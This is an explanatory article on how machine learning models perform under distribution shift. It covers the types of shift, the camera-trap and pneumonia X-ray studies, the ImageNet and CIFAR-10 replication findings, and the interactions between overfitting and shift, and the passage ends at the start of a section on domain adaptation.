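# Out-of-distribution performance of machine learning models: how distribution shift differs from overfitting, and how models are made robust to it

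## What a test score assumes, and the ways that data can change

Out-of-distribution performance is how well a machine learning model does on data that differ systematically from its training data. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a prediction, such as the probability of pneumonia. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit a collection of examples with known answers. The model can still fail on new cases for two reasons. One is overfitting, which means that the model has fitted accidental features of its training examples. The other is distribution shift, which means that the new cases differ systematically from those examples, perhaps because they come from a different hospital, camera or year. More data of the same kind helps with overfitting but may do almost nothing about distribution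 shift.

### What a held-out score measures

Developers usually split their data into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, use the validation set (called the "tuning set" in some fields) to make choices such as when to stop training, and use the test set only to evaluate the finished model.

Grading needs a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$, a number for how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the true answer, or label, is $y$. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose that examples come from some probability distribution $P(x,y)$ over pairs of inputs and labels. The quantity of interest is the expected risk, the average loss over everything $P$ could produce:

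$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute this. What anyone can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss over $n$ actual examples:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the empirical risk on the training set small, hence its name, empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

The test score is also an empirical risk, and it is trustworthy under an assumption with the abbreviation i.i.d., "independent and identically distributed". Identically distributed means that every test example comes from the same $P$, so the average aims at the right number. Independent means that one draw carries no information about the next, so chance errors tend to cancel. For a model fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

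$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f) - R_P(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 test examples, the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one at least 95% of the time. This guarantee doesn't apply to error measured on the training set, because the model was chosen for doing well on those examples. It also requires the test examples to be independent, a condition that is easy to break without noticing. For example, ten frames of one coyote walking past a camera provide little more information than one frame.

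The guarantee applies only to the distribution $P$. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) points out that most guarantees in statistical learning assume that the environment stays unchanged. If the model is used on data from another distribution, the test score is still an excellent estimate of performance on $P$, but that performance no longer matters much.

### Which part of the distribution changes

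Distribution shift means that $P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. That inequality is compatible with almost any change, and the standard vocabulary comes from splitting the joint distribution into factors. There are two ways to do it:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y|x) = P(y)\,P(x|y)$$

*Biquality Learning* (2023) derives four sources of shift from these two products, one for each factor. Three of them have names used throughout the field.

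In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes but the relation $P(y|x)$ stays the same. For example, a speech recogniser trained on young adults might be used in a retirement home. The voices are different, but the correct transcript of any given recording is the same. The shift would not harm a model that had learned $P(y|x)$ perfectly for every input. Real models learn it only approximately, and mostly for inputs similar to their training examples.

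In label shift, the class frequencies $P(y)$ change but the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x|y)$, does not. The usual example is flu, which is more common in winter but has the same symptoms as in summer. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have both fever and cough. If 5% of all patients have flu, a patient with both symptoms has a 30% chance of having it. If 30% of all patients have flu, that chance rises to 77%. Label shift therefore changes $P(y|x)$, through Bayes' rule, and a model that keeps its summer probabilities will underestimate the chance of flu in winter.

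In concept shift, the relation $P(y|x)$ itself changes. The same three-bedroom house, with the same description, sells for a different price ten years later, and a model can't learn the new price from any amount of old sales data. The flu example shows that these categories overlap, so they are best read as statements about which factor stays fixed. The fourth source is a change in $P(x|y)$, as when a new flu strain causes different symptoms.

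A second way to classify shifts is by features of the input, such as colour or background. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) assumes a fixed labelling rule that depends on some features, such as the shape of an aeroplane, while others, such as its colour, have no causal effect on the label. Features of the second kind can cause problems in two ways. In diversity shift, some of their values occur in only one of the two environments, training or test, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches. In correlation shift, the values occur in both environments but are associated differently with the label. The paper's example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where colour is strongly correlated with the label in training and the correlation is reversed in the test.

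Write $p$ and $q$ for the training and test distributions and $z$ for a value of the non-causal features. Let $S$ be the set of values that occur in only one environment and $T$ the set that occur in both. The two measures are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_y |p(y|z)-q(y|z)|\,dz$$

Both $D_{\text{div}}$ and $D_{\text{cor}}$ range from 0 to 1. If every training image is red or green and every test image is blue, $D_{\text{div}}$ is 1. If half the images are red and half green in both environments, and 90% of red images belong to class one in training but only 10% do in the test, $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.8. The definitions assume that class frequencies are the same in both environments, so any label shift must be removed first, for example by reweighting.

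To apply this to real datasets, where nobody has a list of the features, Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell the two environments apart and then estimated the densities of the features it used. Most of the datasets they measured had a lot of one kind of shift and little of the other. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, looks practically the same to a person as its later variant, ImageNet-V2, but the researchers still estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between the two.

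### A new camera and a new hospital

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) examines an unusually clean real-world case of shift. Its dataset has 57,868 images from 20 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, in the American Southwest. The labels cover 15 animal classes and empty frames. The training images came from ten locations. The familiar-location test used the same ten cameras, with training and test images taken on alternate days, because splitting at a single date would have introduced seasonal changes, which are also a shift. The unfamiliar-location test used nine other locations.

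With empty frames left out, the classifier was wrong on 19.06% of images at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. Cropping each image to a box around the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error still more than doubled at new locations, so the scenery outside the box cannot be the only cause of the increase. The two test sets had similar species frequencies overall, so Beery and colleagues thought it unlikely that class frequencies explained the increase. The change of location looks like covariate shift, since a bobcat has the same label at either camera, and Ye and colleagues place the dataset among those with mostly diversity shift.

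Adding more images from each training location raised accuracy at new locations only slightly, by 2.4 points when going from a quarter to half of the available images and by another 0.4 when going from half to all of them. Training on more than two locations, up to ten, also made little difference, though the researchers expected far more than ten to narrow the gap. Detecting animals carried over to new locations better than identifying them, with a detector's score on single frames falling only from about 77 to about 71. *WildIng* (2026) later tested a larger geographic shift by pairing the American images with camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti.

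In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. They evaluated the models by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

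| Training data | New images, same source | Images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Three of the five drops are statistically significant. The other two are the single-source models' results at Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the study could easily have missed a real decline there.

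The joint model scored 0.931 on the mixed images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It could score higher on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861 on the mixture. A network can apply such a rule because it can identify the hospital from the image. A network trained to do this identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays correctly. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame, but most regions of the image were enough on their own.

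Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by building artificial cohorts that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the model scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures have wide error margins, so the fall there is uncertain, but the gain at the two original hospitals clearly did not carry over to Indiana.

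Several shifts are present here. Disease rates differ (label shift), and so do equipment and image processing (covariate shift). Image features that identify the hospital are correlated with pneumonia in the training mixture but are useless for predicting it in Indiana, which is a correlation shift. There is probably some concept shift too, since the labelling software for Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility. The study rules out overfitting in the ordinary sense, because all these scores come from held-out images and training stopped when the validation score stopped improving.

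A model's score can fall even when the new data come from the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays that had an AUC of 0.76 on its first dataset and 0.67 on a second from the same institution, whose collection period ran almost a year later. The drop alone does not establish its cause, and the researchers then tried retraining, fine-tuning, regularisation and 200 new partitions of the first dataset.

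### What people mean by "out-of-distribution"

All of these cases count as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the term means any difference between the training distribution and another distribution. Data from the training distribution are then in-distribution (ID). Farquhar and Gal (2022) object to that definition in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*. They argue that the term's ambiguity could lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. Their objection seems right, because photographs from two consecutive weeks differ in distribution, strictly speaking, and so do photographs and random noise, but success on the first pair is no evidence that a method will work on the second.

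"What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not" proposes four meanings of the term to replace the standard definition: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Going by the names, blurred copies of the training photographs would be an example of a transformed distribution, X-rays from another hospital of a related one, animals outside the list of classes of a complement one, and artificially generated inputs of a synthetic one.

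The third meaning causes the most confusion because a neighbouring field uses it. In OOD detection, the task is to recognise inputs that the model should refuse to classify, and according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work there uses "out-of-distribution" to mean classes absent from training. A new camera angle on a known species would not count. Even this narrower meaning can be hard to apply. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for sorting scanned documents, found that several published studies had used receipts and business cards as out-of-distribution test data, although the benchmark already included receipts under "budget" and business cards under "resume". The researchers could not have known this, because the benchmark's makers had never published definitions of the categories.

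### Why every method needs an assumption

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses a counting argument to show that no training method works under every shift. Suppose there are 10 possible inputs, each labelled yes or no, and the training data include the labels of 7. The other three can be labelled in eight ways, and any one of those inputs is labelled yes in four of them and no in the other four. In general, with $n$ inputs, $k$ labels and $m$ inputs seen, $k^{n-m}$ labellings remain, and each possible label for an unseen input appears in exactly $1/k$ of them. Without some prior reason to favour certain labellings, the data give no basis for predicting the labels of unseen inputs.

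Ordinary learning works because similar inputs tend to have similar labels and, under the i.i.d. assumption, new inputs mostly fall among old ones. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) argues that this regularity is not enough once inputs leave the training range. Two processes can both be smooth and simple, differ by only a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ within the range, and diverge outside it. When the number of examples is far below $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, no selection rule that uses only in-distribution data can reliably pick the right process. That includes cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data as a check. With a noise variance of 1 and a difference of 0.01, the threshold is 10,000 examples. If the two processes agree exactly within the range, no number of in-distribution examples can distinguish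 them.

Unlabelled data from the new setting do not remove the difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift and a small distance between the two input distributions are not enough to guarantee that a learner will succeed with labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new. Suppose, as a toy case, that the training inputs are even numbers, the new inputs are odd numbers over the same range, and the model is a simple cut-off. One fixed rule labels all the numbers, so covariate shift holds, and no cut-off can tell the two sets apart, so the distance between them is small by that measure. But if the rule is "even means no, odd means yes", a model that is perfect in training is wrong on every new input.

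So we need an assumption about how the two distributions are related, and it has to come from outside the training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) adds that even among solvable shifts, one model can hardly handle all of them at once. Someone who wants to use the New York pneumonia model in Indiana might assume that pneumonia looks the same in both places and only its frequency differs. Or they might assume that the lung area of the image predicts pneumonia reliably in both places, while the corners don't. These assumptions require different fixes, and no one can tell from the New York X-rays alone whether either is true.

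## Telling overfitting apart from distribution shift

An artificial example separates the two failures completely. Suppose a model must tell pictures of cows from pictures of camels, half of each, using two clues. The animal's shape matches the label 80% of the time, both in training and in use. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the label 95% of the time in training but only 10% in use. The two clues are independent given the label.

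With unlimited training data, a learner would estimate the training percentages exactly. The background is right and the shape is wrong on 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of training pictures, and the shape is right and the background is wrong on 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. When the two clues disagree, the background is right 19 times out of 23, so the best rule for the training distribution ignores shape.

| Rule | Error on training data | Error on held-out data | Error in use |
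|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Follow the shape | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Memorise 20 pictures | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The background rule is not overfitted, since it does exactly as well on held-out pictures as on training pictures. A developer who compares held-out scores will prefer it to the shape rule, and more data of the same kind will strengthen that preference. Someone who knew the new percentages could beat the shape rule in use by predicting the opposite of what the background suggests, which would be wrong only 10% of the time, but nobody could learn those percentages from the training data.

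The memorising model, by contrast, does badly on any held-out set. Suppose it is trained on just 20 pictures, each with a million irrelevant yes-or-no details, such as whether one pixel is brighter than its neighbour. Each detail has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels, so there is roughly a 60% chance that at least one does. A model that relies on such a detail makes no training errors but is wrong on half of all other pictures. Twenty more training pictures cut the chance that any detail matches every label to about one in a million. The background is then the best clue left, so the extra data remove the overfitting, but the model still learns the background rule.

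In this example, the background is the better clue during training. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) report that real models also rely on backgrounds in easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed. They studied linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps, and traced the failure to a geometric skew and a statistical skew that spurious correlations create in the data.

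A Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with the deposits of later ones, has the same structure as the background rule. Suppose each round of investors has to be twice as large as the one before. A careful investor collects the payout record of 15 rounds, estimates the return from ten of them and checks the estimate against the other five. The estimate passes, and it would pass with any other split, because the payouts were real. But the whole record comes from a period in which new recruits kept arriving. A scheme that began with 10 people needs more than 10 million recruits for its 21st round, and payouts stop when too few people join. A few more rounds of records would have made the investor more confident without reducing the risk, which the investor could have found by asking where the money came from.

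### Three gaps between two test scores

With real data nobody knows the percentages. People see only that a model did well on one test set and worse on another. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split that difference into three parts. Let $S$ be the original test set, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $S'$ a new test set, drawn from $\mathcal{D}'$. Let $L$ be the model's error rate on whichever of these the subscript names. Then

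$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})$$

The adaptivity gap, $L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}$, measures how much the score on $S$ overstates the model's performance because people used $S$ to choose the model. Researchers try many hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the size of each adjustment), keep whatever scores best on the public test set, and publish. Others then build on the published model and do the same. A whole field can overfit to the test set this way without anyone cheating.

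The distribution gap, $L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}$, involves no chance, so it would remain even if both test sets were infinitely large. The generalisation gap, $L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'}$, is small here because nobody used the new test set to build or choose the models, so the gap comes only from random sampling of that set. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin is about one percentage point or less, using an interval tighter than Hoeffding's.

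With large, untouched test sets, the whole 85-point difference for the background rule above is a distribution gap. If someone graded the memorising model on its own 20 training pictures and then on fresh ones from the same source, the roughly 50-point difference would be nearly all adaptivity gap.

Some researchers use "overfitting" to cover more than cases like the memorising model. In the lecture *Generalization bounds, scaling, multimodal models*, Schmidt (2023), one of the researchers behind the decomposition, listed distribution shift among "three forms of overfitting", beside test-set reuse and the ordinary excess of test error over training error. All three make a score look better than it should, but a fresh test set from the same source corrects the score only for overfitting in the narrower sense, which is a good reason to use separate terms.

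The difference between a single model's scores on the old and new test sets gives only the sum of the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models from about a decade of research. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If tuning had produced their high scores, their gains over earlier models should shrink or vanish on new images, and a plot of new accuracy against old should flatten out. If the new images are just harder, all the models should do worse but keep roughly the same order.

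### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The first replication was of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 very small photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) drew new images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They found the search keyword behind every CIFAR-10 image and gave the new set the same mix of keywords. This mattered because the mix within a class could be surprising. The most common keyword for "airplane", for example, was "stealth bomber". One author took the role of the original student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates, and a second discarded unclear ones, as the original researchers had done. After removing near-duplicates they had about 2,000 new images, and they ran no classifier on any of them until the set was complete. All 30 models they then tested did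 worse on the new images than on the original test set.

The 2019 study added more models and a new test set for ImageNet. To build the test set, the team collected photographs from Flickr, the source of the original images, that were uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it. The team sampled ten images for each of the 1,000 classes so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

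Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, far more than sampling error would cause. The table lists six of the models, and its last column is explained below.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
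| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

The order of the models hardly changed. New accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with old accuracy, with a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. Each point that researchers had gained on the old test set was therefore worth more than a point on the new one. This is the opposite of what heavy overfitting to the test set predicts. (Whether such lines appear on other datasets is a question for a later section.)

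The steep slopes do not have to mean that the better models are sturdier. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model as an illustration. Suppose every image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and every classifier has a skill $s$. The chance of a right answer is $\Phi(s - \text{difficulty})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaged over all images, the accuracy is

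$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, the probit scale in the last column, falls by the same amount for every classifier. The four CIFAR-10 models lose between 2.9 and 12.5 points but fall almost equally on the probit scale. A uniform increase in difficulty can therefore account for their drops, and the best network loses few points because its accuracy is so close to 100%. On ImageNet, the best network falls slightly further than AlexNet on the probit scale, which could be due to a small adaptivity gap or a wider spread of difficulty in the new images.

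Cross-validation provides more direct evidence against test-set reuse as the cause of the drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training set into five parts, held out each part in turn, and retrained three models on the other four parts plus the original test images. Researchers had not spent years selecting models for their scores on the held-out parts, so if such selection had inflated the official score, scores on these parts should have been lower, but they were not. The VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts, 93.6% on the official test set, and 84.9% on the new images.

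Other factors also explained too little of the drop in accuracy on the new images. About 8% of the original CIFAR-10 test images had near-duplicates in the training set, but removing them would lower a typical score by only 0.6 points. Retuning a model's hyperparameters on the new images raised its accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%. Nine graduate students who labelled the hardest images from both sets did about equally well on each.

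Two of the checks are hard to reconcile with a large distribution gap. A network trained to tell old CIFAR-10 images from new ones reached at most 53.1% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training set raised accuracy on the remaining ones by at most half a point. A network therefore could not easily detect what made the new images harder, or learn it from a small sample. A shift in average difficulty could fit both results, but these experiments don't establish it.

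As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison across models can't rule out that test-set reuse inflated every score by about the same amount, because that would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. Later work makes a large constant inflation less likely. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. Each run drew 30 hyperparameter settings and picked a winner twice, once by validation score and once by test score. On CIFAR-10, both methods gave the same test accuracy in 48.3% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same setting. On the image benchmarks, the average advantage of tuning on the test set was about half the ordinary variation between runs, and rankings barely changed. The experiment shows that one round of tuning does little harm, but a research field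 tries far more than 30 settings in ten years, and the experiment did not test how the harm accumulates. For evidence on accumulation, Schmidt points to an analysis of 120 machine learning competitions and a replication of the MNIST digits after more than 20 years of use, neither of which found much overfitting.

It is unclear why reusing a test set does so little damage. One suggestion is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best, so little information about individual test images leaks into their choices. Another is that competitive models are too similar to exploit chance features of the test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), on AI agents that do machine learning research, also cites evidence that test sets with many classes are harder to overfit.

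The first suggestion has limits. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies leaderboards that score each submission on several criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test-set size needed for reliable results grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions $k$. If the number of criteria also grows logarithmically, the required size can grow like $\sqrt{k}$. For a million submissions, ignoring constants, $\log k$ is about 14 and $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet report essentially one number, so their good record may not extend to newer benchmarks that report many.

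### What made the new ImageNet images harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that accuracy depended on selection frequency, the share of workers who had ticked an image. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs and checked all the labels by hand. Compared with the original images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that matched the original selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower on a set in which at least 70% of workers had ticked each image, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most frequently ticked images. The choice of selection frequency, which most people would regard as a detail of data cleaning, thus moved accuracy by about 14 points.

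*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that images in the matched set had lower true selection frequencies, on average, than those in ImageNet. About ten workers judged each image, so each measured frequency was a noisy estimate of the true one. The Flickr pool also contained many more poor images than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs. A Flickr image that scored 75% was therefore more likely to have a true frequency below 75%, while an ImageNet image with the same score was more likely to have one above it.

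They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones that land heads every time, those fair coins will have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time on later flips.

In their simplest model, the true selection frequencies follow a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ in the Flickr pool and $a+1$ and $b$ in ImageNet, and $n$ workers judge each image. The "matched" set is then a mixture in which a fraction $n/(n+a+b)$ has the ImageNet distribution and the rest has that of the unfiltered pool. With $a=b=2$, 29% of the set is effectively unfiltered when ten workers judge each image, and 9% when 40 do.

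Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with 71% and 73% in the first study. After correcting for the remaining noise, they estimated that the difference in selection frequency explains 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop, leaving 3.6 points (±1.5) unexplained. Stricter recruitment of workers probably caused part of the increase in selection frequencies, but the bias also appears in the first study's data. When the researchers redid the matching with five judgements per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14.

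This correction shows that the new set differed mostly in containing more images that people hesitate to assign to the class. The 8.1 points are still a distribution gap, though an unintended one, and overfitting is still not the main explanation.

The correction weakens one argument against overfitting. The ImageNet slope falls from 1.13 in their analysis to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so it is no longer clearly above 1. The remaining 3.6 points could come from test-set reuse, further differences between the distributions, or biases that the correction leaves out, such as some workers being more generous than others. Test-set reuse could therefore account for a few points at most on ImageNet. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, where the team matched keywords instead of using selection frequencies.

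### When overfitting and shift combine

Overfitting and distribution shift can lower a model's score separately, but they can also interact. A model may overfit in a way that lowers its score only slightly on data from the training distribution but greatly on data from a different one.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, analyse a version of the cow-and-camel problem in which shape always agrees with the label, while the background agrees 90% of the time in training and 50% in use. The background is the stronger signal, so the model learns it faster, which leaves it wrong on the 10% of training pictures with an unusual background. If the pictures have no individual quirks, such as their own patterns of irrelevant pixels, the model can reduce those errors only by learning shape, and it ends up right everywhere. If they do have quirks, the model can memorise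 the exceptions instead. The training loss then goes to zero, so further training doesn't teach the model to use shape. On new pictures it follows the background, which makes it wrong on 10% of pictures from the training distribution and on 50% in use.

For linear models, they prove that this outcome persists even as the number of training pictures grows without limit, if there are enough irrelevant details and the background signal is strong enough. More data therefore does not always prevent memorisation when a spurious correlation is present. Measuring accuracy on held-out exceptions would reveal the problem, which average held-out accuracy would mostly hide. In their comparison on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, ordinary training reached 95.6% accuracy on average and 47.2% on the worst subgroup. Their account predicts such a gap, though it could also arise without memorisation.

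A second interaction involves benign overfitting, in which a model fits its training data perfectly, including random errors in the labels, and still predicts new data from the same distribution almost as well as possible. In linear regression this happens when the inputs vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the signal, and very weakly in a huge number of others. The model stores the label errors as small weights spread over the weak directions. New inputs hardly vary in those directions, so the stored errors hardly affect the predictions.

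Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, worked out what happens when the inputs change. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $k$ the number of strong directions and $R$ the effective number of weak ones. Suppose the shift multiplies the variance of the inputs by $\alpha$ in the strong directions and by $\beta$ in the weak ones. Up to constant factors, the extra squared error per unit of label noise is

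$$V_{\text{ID}} \approx \frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}, \qquad V_{\text{OOD}} \approx \alpha\,\frac{k}{n} + \beta\,\frac{n}{R}$$

With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the two terms are 0.01 each in distribution, and the overfitting is harmless. If a new camera adds grain that multiplies the variance in the weak directions by 50, the total rises from 0.02 to 0.51. The model had already fit the label errors, but they had little effect on its predictions before the grain was added. With 10 million weak directions, the same grain would raise the total only to about 0.015, because each label error is spread over many more directions.

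A shift can also lower the error. Blurring removes fine detail, which makes $\beta$ smaller. In experiments on real images, Mallinar and colleagues found that blur could bring the error below its in-distribution level, while added noise raised it. They saw the same pattern in neural networks whose inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples.

Other theoretical results differ on whether benign overfitting harms out-of-distribution performance. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) proves that, under a significant shift in the inputs, a benignly overfitted model can be near-optimal in distribution but have an excess error out of distribution that doesn't vanish with more data. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, prove that overfitting can remain benign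 under covariate shift if the new inputs satisfy certain structural conditions. These results are compatible because they assume different shifts.

### When more data makes things worse

Under concept shift, where the relation between input and label changes, more training data can make a model perform worse. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) derives the exact point at which this begins for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Let $\beta$ now stand for the list of true weights in training and $\tilde\beta$ for the list of true weights in use. Two numbers describe the shift: $\kappa$, the length of $\tilde\beta$ divided by the length of $\beta$, and $\theta$, the angle between them.

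With no data, ridge regression sets all its weights to zero. With infinite data, it learns $\beta$ perfectly. If the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the squared errors in use, leaving out unavoidable noise, are

$$R_0 = \kappa^2\,\|\beta\|^2, \qquad R_\infty = (1 - 2\kappa\cos\theta + \kappa^2)\,\|\beta\|^2$$

A model trained on infinite data has lower error than one trained on no data only if $\kappa\cos\theta > \tfrac12$. Nguyen and colleagues show that, with very many features and a penalty tuned optimally for the training distribution, the error moves steadily from its no-data value to its infinite-data value as data accumulate. When $\kappa\cos\theta$ is below $\tfrac12$, each additional example therefore increases the error on average.

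Suppose the weights in a house-price model all shrink to 80% of their old values. In units of $\|\beta\|^2$, where $\beta$ is the vector of old weights, ignoring the features gives an error of 0.64 and learning the old weights gives 0.04, so old data help. If the weights shrink to 40%, the errors are 0.16 and 0.36, so old data hurt. If the weights keep their size but change direction, old data help only when the angle between the old and new weights is less than 60 degrees. If some features keep their weights and the others become irrelevant, old data help only when the surviving features carry more than half of the signal.

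The same happens in the cow-and-camel example, where a model with no data guesses and is wrong 50% of the time, while a model with unlimited data relies on the background and is wrong 90% of the time. These results apply to adding more data from the old distribution, and are not evidence against collecting pictures with different backgrounds.

When features differ in how much they vary, the error can both rise and fall as training data grows. A model needs more data to learn the effect of a feature that varies little. If the shift affects only such features, adding data first lowers the error, as the model learns the relations that still hold after the shift, and later raises it, as the model learns those that don't. If the shift affects the features that vary most, the error can rise first and fall later.

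These formulas are exact only for an idealised linear model, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested for the effect in other models. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to infer a linear rule from examples in its input and apply it to a new case. When the new case followed a sufficiently different rule, longer lists of examples made the predictions worse, in close agreement with the theory. They also trained simple classifiers on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They then shuffled the lowest-variance components of the test images between pictures, so that those components were no longer related to the labels. When they left only a few components unshuffled, classifiers trained on more images scored lower than those trained on fewer.

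## The first view: find out what the target looks like and correct for it

The most direct response to a distribution shift is to measure it and correct for it. A hospital in Indiana that wants to use the New York pneumonia model has thousands of its own X-rays on file, even if nobody has labelled them. Those images contain information about how Indiana's patients and machines differ from New York's, but ordinary training doesn't use it.

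Researchers call the training distribution the source and the distribution the model is used on the target. Domain adaptation is training with the help of target data. Usually there are many labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled inputs from the target, because inputs are easy to collect and labelling them often requires an expert.

### Weighting the training examples

Suppose a training set is 80% young people and 20% old people, but the people the model will serve are 30% young and 70% old. The model is wrong on 5% of young people and 20% of old people. Its average error is 8% on the training distribution and 15.5% in use, although its error rate within each group is unchanged.

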